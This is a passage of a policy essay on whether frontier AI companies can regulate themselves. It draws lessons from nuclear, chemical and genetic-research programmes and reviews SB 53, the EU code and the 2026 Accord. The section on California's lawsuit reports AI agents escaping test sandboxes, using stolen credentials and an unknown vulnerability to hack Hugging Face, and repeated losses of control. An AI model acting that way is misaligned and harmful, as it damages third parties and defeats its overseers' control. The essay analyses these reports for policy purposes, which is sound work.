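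The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, also regulated the plants. It carried out thousands of inspections a year, and GAO found no evidence that it was using the institute's evaluations in place of them. King and Lenox report that the institute twice shared its assessment of a plant with the agency, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored its peers therefore risked losing the income from a reactor, a far larger penalty than embarrassment at a conference.

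The arrangement depended on secrecy. The agency's inspectors could read the institute's reports but not take them away. GAO also found that, about 12 times in two years, the agency decided not to publish a safety notice because the institute had already warned the industry privately. Confidentiality probably made managers more candid, but it prevented the public from checking whether the system worked.

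### How much credit does the institute deserve?

Rees considers the institute highly successful, and US plants did improve. According to government energy statistics, they produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. A plant that rarely has to stop for faults is probably better run, but output measures reliability more directly than safety. Commercial pressure to produce more electricity could also have contributed to the increase.

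In the more than 45 years since Three Mile Island, the US has run roughly 100 power reactors without a meltdown, but serious accidents are too rare for this record to prove much. Even if the true rate were one meltdown every 15 years across all the reactors, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 45 years. The record is therefore better evidence that the industry is not very dangerous than of how safe it has become.

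Every US nuclear utility joined the institute, so researchers also can't estimate its effect by comparing members with non-members, the way King and Lenox did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to adopt a programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify.

The government was also changing its practices in those years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces nuclear safety culture to the protest movements against new plants and says that the accident led to more regulation and tougher enforcement. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, is much less complimentary about the regulator. It counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that plants had still not made, some for problems the regulator had declared resolved as early as 1978. If that is right, regulation alone doesn't explain the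 industry's progress, but peer pressure hadn't got those improvements made either.

The institute probably made plants safer, because its inspectors had expertise, regular access and a way to make chief executives pay attention. But it is unknown how much of the gain came from the regulator, so the institute's record supports self-regulation only when a strong regulator backs it.

### Genetic research: a pause, then rules for grants

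In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers around the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The signatories had no power to enforce this moratorium, but researchers appear to have observed it.

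About 150 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where AI researchers later drew up their own principles. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that depended on the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed a more secure laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it. They also agreed that nobody should yet do the most dangerous experiments.

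In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach. Universities that took its money had to set up committees to review experiments, and they could lose their grants if they broke the rules. Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal funding after he used recombinant DNA on patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, though many said they would follow them.

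Politicians were also ready to act. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of the experiments planned at Harvard and MIT. Congress considered several bills over the next two years but passed none, partly because scientists could point to existing rules.

This research has caused no known outbreak. But the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years, as new evidence suggested that most of the experiments were less dangerous than scientists had feared, so the absence of outbreaks doesn't prove that the guidelines prevented a disaster. The episode is better evidence that researchers will accept a delay of several months when respected colleagues ask for it and nobody expects to get ahead by refusing.

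Critics object that the scientists defined the problem too narrowly. The Asilomar organisers kept the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to start and end the moratorium. The narrow agenda helped the participants reach agreement in a few days, since biologists knew a good deal about containing bacteria and had no special authority on the other questions. But leaving out biological weapons was a serious omission, because the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the conference, was secretly expanding a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

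AI developers are also tempted to define safety by the problems they know how to measure. Hagendorff found this pattern in ethics guidelines.

### Conditions for success

The table compares the three cases on five conditions that might explain their results.

| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Genetic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | 130 to 160 companies in the 1990s | 26 utilities by about 2011 | Many laboratories, one main funder |
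| Shared damage from one accident | Yes, mostly to reputation | Yes, to reputation and finances | Yes, through public alarm |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, then certified management systems | Visits by peers about every 17 months | Review by university committees |
| Credible sanction | Expulsion, never used | Higher insurance costs, possible shutdown | Loss of grants |
| State ready to step in | Yes, through growing environmental law | Yes, a regulator that licensed every plant | Yes, the NIH, Congress and local councils |

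Three cases can't show which conditions self-regulation needs, but they do rule out some simple answers. Shared damage was not enough to make it work in the chemical industry after Bhopal. Nor was a government willing to regulate, because the law did not enforce the industry's voluntary code. A small membership helps companies watch each other, but self-regulation worked in genetic research without one because so many laboratories depended on the same funder.

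The credible sanction is the clearest difference between the chemical programme and the other two. King and Lenox similarly suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. King's later list, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, adds a forum where members can negotiate new rules as circumstances change. Such a forum would matter a great deal in AI, where a safety test can become outdated within months.

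### How frontier AI companies compare

Frontier AI easily meets the condition of having few members. Six companies signed the Accord, and the Future of Life Institute graded nine. The nuclear institute had 26 utilities with reactors on 66 sites, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. But nobody can run a US reactor without a licence, so the institute could be sure it covered the whole industry. A new AI developer can start work without joining anything, and anyone can download and alter a model whose weights are public.

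An accident at one AI company might lead to strict rules for all of them, which gives each a reason to care what the others do. But competition between them weakens this incentive. If one company's AI agents break into a customer's systems, the customer can move to a rival, which then profits from the accident. Most nuclear utilities in 1979 sold electricity to captive customers in their own region, so they could not gain business this way. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, list this lack of competition among the reasons for the nuclear institute's success.

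A law could require every frontier developer to help cover the costs of a rival's worst accidents, as nuclear reactor owners do. Each developer would then want to know how careful its rivals were. Companies are unlikely to volunteer for this, particularly those that consider themselves the safest.

AI companies could copy inspection more readily than any other part of the nuclear model, and Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would be a step toward it. Inspectors on loan from a competitor would see trade secrets that could help their own employer. Independent evaluators would avoid that problem but may know less about how a frontier company works. Evaluators would also need to visit more often than every 17 months, since a developer can release several models in that time.

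Self-regulation also depends on inspecting the right things. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill notes in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) that BP reported a fall of about 75% in injuries and spills from 1999. In the same period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Investigators found that the company had paid attention to everyday injuries, such as slips and sprains, and neglected hazards that could cause a catastrophe. An AI company could similarly report fewer offensive answers from its chatbot every year without learning whether its agents might escape a test environment.

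Frontier AI most obviously lacks a credible sanction, and the Accord provides for none. Confidential rankings shown to chief executives would be easy to introduce, but executives who compete for the same customers may care more about falling behind on capabilities than about coming last on safety. Heavier penalties raise a legal problem that the chemical industry also had. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often restrict how far companies can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement. The nuclear institute could leave the most expensive consequences to insurers and the regulator.

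It is unclear whether a government would step in. Some already impose legal duties on AI developers, but no US agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors, and President Trump opposes regulation. The NIH's method of attaching conditions to funding would not transfer easily either, because private investors pay for most frontier development. Governments could still refuse to buy from careless developers, though this would matter less to a company with millions of other customers.

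The oil spill commission concluded that the offshore industry would not adequately reduce the risk of accidents without effective government oversight, and that oversight alone would not be enough. Frontier AI probably needs both self-regulation and government oversight, because companies know their own systems best but have strong reasons to overlook inconvenient faults.

### Rivalry between countries

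The comparison between nuclear power and AI is weakest when applied to competition between countries. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences points out that a nuclear accident in one country can harm the industry in others. But a country gains no strategic lead by running its nuclear plants carelessly, whereas many politicians and executives believe it could gain one by developing AI faster.

The earlier programmes spread abroad. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Britain set up its own body to review genetic experiments soon after Asilomar. But a code is much easier to copy than to enforce. The nuclear institute's members all answered to a single regulator, whereas no regulator has authority over both American and Chinese AI developers. Even a verified arms-control treaty would rely on governments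 to police their own companies.

An American institute for AI could still reduce the risk from American models, which would be worthwhile even if foreign developers ignored the institute. But whenever inspectors asked for an expensive change, the company could argue that complying would help China, and officials in Washington might be sympathetic.

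## Do voluntary promises lead to law or delay it?

Voluntary promises have sometimes led to law and sometimes delayed it. California now requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and the European Union accepts a voluntary code as a way to show compliance with its AI Act. California's attorney general is also trying to use OpenAI's safety statements against the company in court. But some companies fought stricter rules while making promises, and California's law mostly requires what leading developers had already agreed to do. The Accord could still lead to law or delay it.

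### Drafts of law or a substitute for it

On one view, voluntary guidelines are drafts of later law. Companies and experts try out rules while legislators are still learning about a technology, and legislators then adopt the rules that seem to work. The EU's history partly fits this view. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published non-binding guidelines with seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and transparency. The preamble to the AI Act of 2024 refers to those guidelines, and the Act's binding rules for high-risk systems cover several of the same subjects.

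Critics think companies offer guidelines to prevent legislation. They call this "ethics washing", which means using ethical talk to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), Ben Wagner argues that companies present ethics as an alternative to enforceable rules. He also describes "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever principles suit what it already does. This is easy because companies have dozens of sets of principles to choose from.

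Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, was one of four ethicists among the 52 members of the EU's expert group. He helped draft its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never allow, which included lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019), he reports that industry representatives insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the published guidelines contained none. He concludes that industry encourages ethical debate to delay effective regulation.

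Five years later the AI Act banned social scoring, so the lack of a red line in the guidelines did not keep that ban out of the law. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons because it exempts military systems, partly on the grounds that defence is a matter for member states. Metzinger's account is good evidence that companies weakened the guidelines, but it can't show that the guidelines delayed the law, because nobody knows when the EU would have acted without them.

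In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at MIT's Media Lab, says governments can leave ethics voluntary, pass moderate laws that require technical adjustments at little cost to profits, or pass restrictive laws that curb or ban some uses. Ochigame argues that technology companies support voluntary ethics and moderate laws to avoid restrictive ones. If that is right, a new law refutes the charge of ethics washing only if it requires something that companies would have refused to promise.

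In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti argues that companies which use ethics as public relations and critics who dismiss ethics altogether make a similar mistake. Both treat ethics as a tool for winning an argument, when moral philosophy is a way of working out which policies are justified. Lawmakers need moral philosophy too, because a legislator who wants to ban social scoring has to explain what is wrong with it, and existing law may not supply the answer.

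### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

California has made safety frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

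The largest change is that companies now have a legal duty to follow their frameworks and risk a lawsuit if they don't, whereas in 2024 they risked bad press. But SB 53 still leaves much of the content to the company, including the choice of thresholds and safeguards. The framework has to explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

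The first public dispute came within six weeks. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that had reached that risk level, apparently without those safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called its wording "ambiguous".

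SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so ambiguous wording helps the company that wrote it. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, because a company that promised to halt development at a threshold would break the law by continuing past it, while one whose framework says only that it "may consider" halting would not.

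Under SB 53, a company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When Anthropic dropped part of its commitment to pause in February 2026, it had to explain the change publicly, but it didn't need anyone's permission.

In September 2024, a year before he signed SB 53, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required outside audits and let the state sue developers that failed to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Newsom objected that it covered the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

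Companies were less united against SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI said it did not oppose the bill, but Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which helped draft it, disputes this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he alleges that OpenAI wrote to Newsom seeking to "gut" the bill by removing all requirements for companies that worked with the federal government on AI evaluation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had only submitted comments on harmonising the bill with other standards.

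If Calvin describes the letter correctly, OpenAI wanted a voluntary arrangement with a federal agency to replace a legal duty to the state. We would expect such a request if Wagner's argument is right. But the request evidently failed, since SB 53 does not exempt companies that cooperate with federal testers.

SB 53 supports the view of guidelines as drafts of laws, because legislators took a document that companies had invented and made it compulsory. It also fits Ochigame's prediction, because it placed little burden on companies and became law, while the bill with audits and liability did not.

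### Europe's code shows how to comply

The EU worked in the opposite order. It passed the AI Act first and then used a voluntary document to fill in the details.

Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties are broad, and the Act does not specify which tests to run. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes more specific measures in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

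A company that signs the code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses has the same legal duties, but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signing therefore reduces work and uncertainty, which is a more dependable incentive than reputation.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the early signatories on the Commission's list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show compliance with the other duties by different means. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers were also missing from the list.

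Meta's refusal didn't exempt it from the Act, under which the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far more than California could win for a single violation of SB 53.

But outsiders may find the European arrangement harder to check. SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks. The European code requires signatories to give theirs to the Commission's AI Office, but they often have to publish at most a summary. A signatory with no public framework may be complying fully, and only the Commission would know.

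This code cannot have prevented the AI Act, which already existed, but companies could have used the drafting process to make the law easier to satisfy. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that the drafters gave model developers better access than most other participants by holding separate workshops for them. Metzinger made a similar complaint in 2019. This time, however, the Commission can enforce the Act regardless of what the code leaves out.

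### When a promise becomes evidence

A promise can also gain legal force without any new law on AI. Consumer law generally prohibits companies from deceiving the public, so a company takes a legal risk whenever it describes its safeguards. If an incident or a leak suggests the description was wrong, a regulator can sue, and a court decides whether the statement was likely to mislead people.

American regulators have enforced privacy promises this way since the late 1990s, although the United States has no general federal privacy law. In 2012 Facebook settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and agreed to an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The Commission had turned a voluntary promise into a duty with a large penalty, though this took most of a decade.

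The method works only for statements specific enough to be false. Courts usually treat vague boasts, such as a company's claim that it cares deeply about safety, as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on. But if a company says its staff monitor every test, a court can compare that claim with the company's own records.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's foundation and its business arm in San Francisco Superior Court. The case is mainly about the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of experimental agents and lasted about two and a half days.

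One claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* identifies several of OpenAI's safety statements as misleading. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It had also described robust monitoring and secure test environments, known as sandboxes, strong enough to stop its models from escaping and doing damage.

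In its complaint, however, the state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or left out protections while training and testing its models. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were using other people's resources, and that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later.

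OpenAI could answer that safeguards sometimes fail even when a company describes them honestly. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the company, its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. But this defence would work better for the statements about sandboxes than for the one about constant oversight, since OpenAI's logs should record whether anyone was watching. California law also requires the state to prove only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

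The other claim is public nuisance, which under California law means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs its social value. This claim doesn't depend on OpenAI's promises, so the state could have made it against a company that had never mentioned safety.

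California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates, including monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

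The penalties might be trivial. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted each customer who saw a misleading statement, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

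Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that the 80 are losses of control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) says the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says it has briefed the attorney general's office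 several times and has found no other incident as severe.

No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial might keep much of that evidence private.

Other states have tried similar claims over different harms. The Florida Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while the product encouraged self-harm and violence. The California case goes further by applying deception law to how a company tests unreleased models.

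If California wins, OpenAI's statements will have created legal duties regardless of what the company intended. That would strongly support the view that promises lead to law. But deception law mainly requires honesty, and companies with weak safeguards can comply most easily by no longer praising them. California also relied partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so other companies may decide to disclose less. SB 53 limits how far the largest developers can do this, because it requires them to publish a framework in any case.

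### The Accord's four layers

The Accord calls on its six signatories to adopt four layers of control, and on 3 December 2026 they agreed with the Trump administration on initial dates. The table combines the Accord's wording, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), with the dates CNA reported.

| Layer | What the companies promised | First dates |
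|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
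| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the teams and auditors | "Aim" to meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September. By New Year, anyone will be able to ask whether each company has named an auditor. But a company that has hired an auditor may not have completed an audit, and the deadline for setting minimum standards is a month after the deadline for hiring the people who will check the companies' controls. A company that promised only to "aim" for a board meeting also won't clearly have broken its word if the meeting happens in March.

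Business Standard notes that the Accord sets no single testing method for the audits and no common, government-appointed auditor. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. Until they agree on these, one company's audit may be much stricter than another's.

A company that misses the dates faces no penalty under the Accord. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord also covers only those who signed it. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

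Wagner proposed several conditions that a serious ethics commitment should meet, including early participation by outsiders, independent oversight, and a clear statement of how the commitment relates to existing law. The Accord partly meets the oversight condition through the auditors. It does worse on participation, because its signatories are a president and six executives whose companies it covers.

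The Accord contains one cautious sentence about legislation: as the technology evolves, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ..." The companies also commit to the controls whether or not a law requires them. A legislator could quote this passage as an invitation to write a statute, but a company could also quote it to argue that it is too early for one, because the sentence gives no date and "may" commits nobody to supporting a statute.

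The Accord might gain some legal force without becoming law. Suppose a company tells customers that an independent auditor has confirmed its controls, when the auditor has found serious faults. A state could bring the same kind of deception claim that California has brought against OpenAI. The claim would depend on the false statement, so a company that missed its deadlines and said nothing would be harder to sue this way.

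### Government access without a licence

The administration had taken a similar approach to testing. A June 2026 executive order provides for voluntary government access to AI models and explicitly does not require licensing.

Under a licensing system, officials who found a dangerous fault in a model could block its release, whereas under voluntary access they have to persuade the company to act. Developers can also refuse access, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. Access still has some value for future lawmaking, because officials who have tested several models will be better able to write a rule that fits them. A disclaimer in an executive order also does not prevent Congress from creating a licence later.

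In October 2023, three months after the first companies accepted the White House commitments, President Biden made part of their promise mandatory with an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. As Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"* recounts, Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about 15 months after it was issued, but the companies' original promise remained in place.

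Trump's order of December 2025 also told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The administration is encouraging voluntary promises while attacking binding laws, which is the best recent evidence for critics of ethics washing. But it is evidence more of the administration's motives than of the companies', and some companies may want binding rules that the administration does not want.

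### Telling a draft from a substitute

Both views predict that promises will be followed by some kind of law, so the order of events can't show which is right. They differ more in how they predict companies will respond when someone tries to make a promise binding. A company that means its promise has already accepted the burden of keeping it, so it should welcome a law with the same content, which would impose that burden on its rivals too. A company that made the promise to keep law away should oppose even that law.

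By this test, Anthropic's support for SB 53 suggests that it meant its promise, and the letter that Calvin describes counts against OpenAI. But a company may sincerely follow a safety framework and still oppose a statute because it fears that the law will lock in today's methods, or that fifty states will each write a different version. A large company may also support a law because smaller rivals will struggle to comply.

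If legislators adopt only what companies have volunteered, promises limit regulation as well as providing a draft for it. SB 53 looks somewhat like this, though its whistleblower protections and its duty to report serious incidents go beyond what many companies had promised. The AI Act is a better example of a law that goes further, because it contains outright bans and large fines that the 2019 guidelines lacked.

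Voluntary promises may bring a law forward and also weaken it. For example, a legislature that would have passed a strict law in 2028 might instead pass a mild one in 2026 because companies published frameworks, and then move on to other subjects. People could then disagree about whether the promises sped up regulation or prevented it, depending on whether they judged the law by its date or by its audit requirements.

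If a lawmaker dropped or voted against a bill and cited the companies' promises as the reason, that would be direct evidence of delay. Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was about the bill's design. Trump's remark that AI companies should police themselves comes closer, but he had opposed new regulation before the Accord existed. The Accord may have given him a better argument for a position he already held.

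After the January deadline, the signatories can show what they intended. If they support a statute that makes the four layers compulsory, penalizes violations and covers companies that didn't sign, the Accord will have served as a draft of the law. If they miss the dates, or cite the Accord as a reason for states not to legislate, Metzinger's complaint about buying time will apply to it.

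## What can national governments do, and what stops them?

A national law can bind every AI developer that does business in a country, including those that would not follow voluntary guidelines. As of early December 2026, the United States had no such law for frontier models. Lawmakers disagree about what to require and which models to cover, companies lobby over the details, and the federal government and the states both claim the right to regulate. The European Union has a law but has only begun to enforce it. The November 2026 elections improved the chances of a US federal law, although voters expressed clearer views on data centres than on frontier models, and President Trump could veto a bill.

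### What a law adds to a promise

The Accord covers only the six companies that signed it, while a statute applies to companies whether or not they agree to it. Meta refused to join the EU's code of practice, for example, but the AI Act still binds it.

A law also applies equally to rivals, which matters most when precautions are expensive. In the earlier example of a race between two companies, each was tempted to skip precautions. A law with a large enough expected penalty would remove that temptation, and neither company would have to trust the other. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed to this temptation when arguing for mandatory standards. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would regulate themselves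 instead of maximising profit.

Governments can also demand information. California's attorney general had to investigate OpenAI to learn how often the company had lost control of its AI agents. A reporting law would require every large developer to disclose the same information.

But bad rules do more harm when they are compulsory. A company can drop a guideline that turns out to be useless, while everyone has to obey a useless law until the legislature repeals it.

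### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can easily control a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is a good example. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. By the time researchers had strong evidence that even low exposure harmed children, refineries and car engines relied on lead. The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s but did not ban it for ordinary road vehicles until 1996.

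On 16 September 2026, two Republican senators disagreed over whether Congress should regulate advanced AI before studying it further. John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to speed through a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that Congress should understand the technology first, and proposed a committee to study it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. Paul's worry that the bill might cover software that helps doctors with prescriptions was reasonable, but so was Kennedy's concern about delay. The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'* notes that many Republicans already hesitate to interfere with an industry that is driving US investment and stock market gains. This reluctance will probably grow as the industry does.

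Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. For AI, this favours laws with expiry dates, technical thresholds that a regulator can update, and reporting duties. Reporting duties impose little burden, and if the risks turn out to be large, the reports will help legislators write the next law.

Once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, no law can recall them. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told Reuters that a bipartisan bill under negotiation relied too much on disclosure after incidents, when the aim should be to prevent them. Reports of near misses would partly meet his objection, because legislators could learn from them before anyone was seriously harmed.

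### Which models should a law cover?

Most AI laws and bills try to cover only a few powerful models, usually identified by how much computation went into training them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can estimate this figure before training begins, so they know in advance which rules will apply, and university laboratories can be confident that their models will fall below the thresholds.

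Thresholds based on computing power can miss dangerous models because they measure what went into a model instead of what it can do. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, a model with a dangerous ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take an eighth of that in two years, well below California's threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch such models would also bring in many harmless ones.

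Revenue is easier to measure but has even less to do with danger. A draft bill by two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would apply its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties would not apply to a laboratory with no products and a $2 billion research budget. Anthropic's draft bill would cover that laboratory if it trained very large models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's bill covers developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending.

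A third approach defines models by what they can do. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, lists abilities such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the model down. These abilities are much closer to what people fear, but a developer can't be sure whether a model has them until it has trained and tested the model.

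None of these problems is a good reason to have no law. EU law lets the Commission add a model below the threshold, and a company can argue that its model above the threshold should not count. A rough threshold does little damage when crossing it brings only a light duty, such as filing a report, but it matters much more when crossing it means a ban.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to separate objections to a bill's design from the influence of those who object. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train, and required developers to be able to shut them down completely. Before the final vote in August 2024, its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, dropped plans for a new state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for changes like these and afterwards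 said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. One of his reasons was that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This is a reasonable criticism of a computing threshold, but it would normally lead to a broader law, and the legislature had not sent him one.

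Besides the companies, the bill's opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and some academics and open-source developers, who feared liability for altered copies of their models. We can't tell how Newsom would have decided without the companies' lobbying. The August amendments are clearer evidence of their influence, since Wiener adopted several changes Anthropic had asked for.

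A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. Opponents had delayed regulation and helped to weaken it, but did not prevent it.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and technology investors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a funding network backed by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other technology investors, wants light federal regulation. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic, supports candidates who favour stricter rules.

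NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 candidates (59%) won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates (85%) won, with two races still undecided. However, many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the combined money AI and cryptocurrency committees spent in competitive races went to losing candidates.

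The clearest contest between the two networks was a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost even though the network supporting him spent more, so money alone did not decide the race.

Spending can still affect legislation without deciding elections. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may hesitate to sponsor a similar law, and nobody can count the bills deterred this way. But writing an AI law evidently doesn't end a political career, since Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's law, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

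### What companies want when they ask for regulation

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for federal rules. The details show which rules they would accept.

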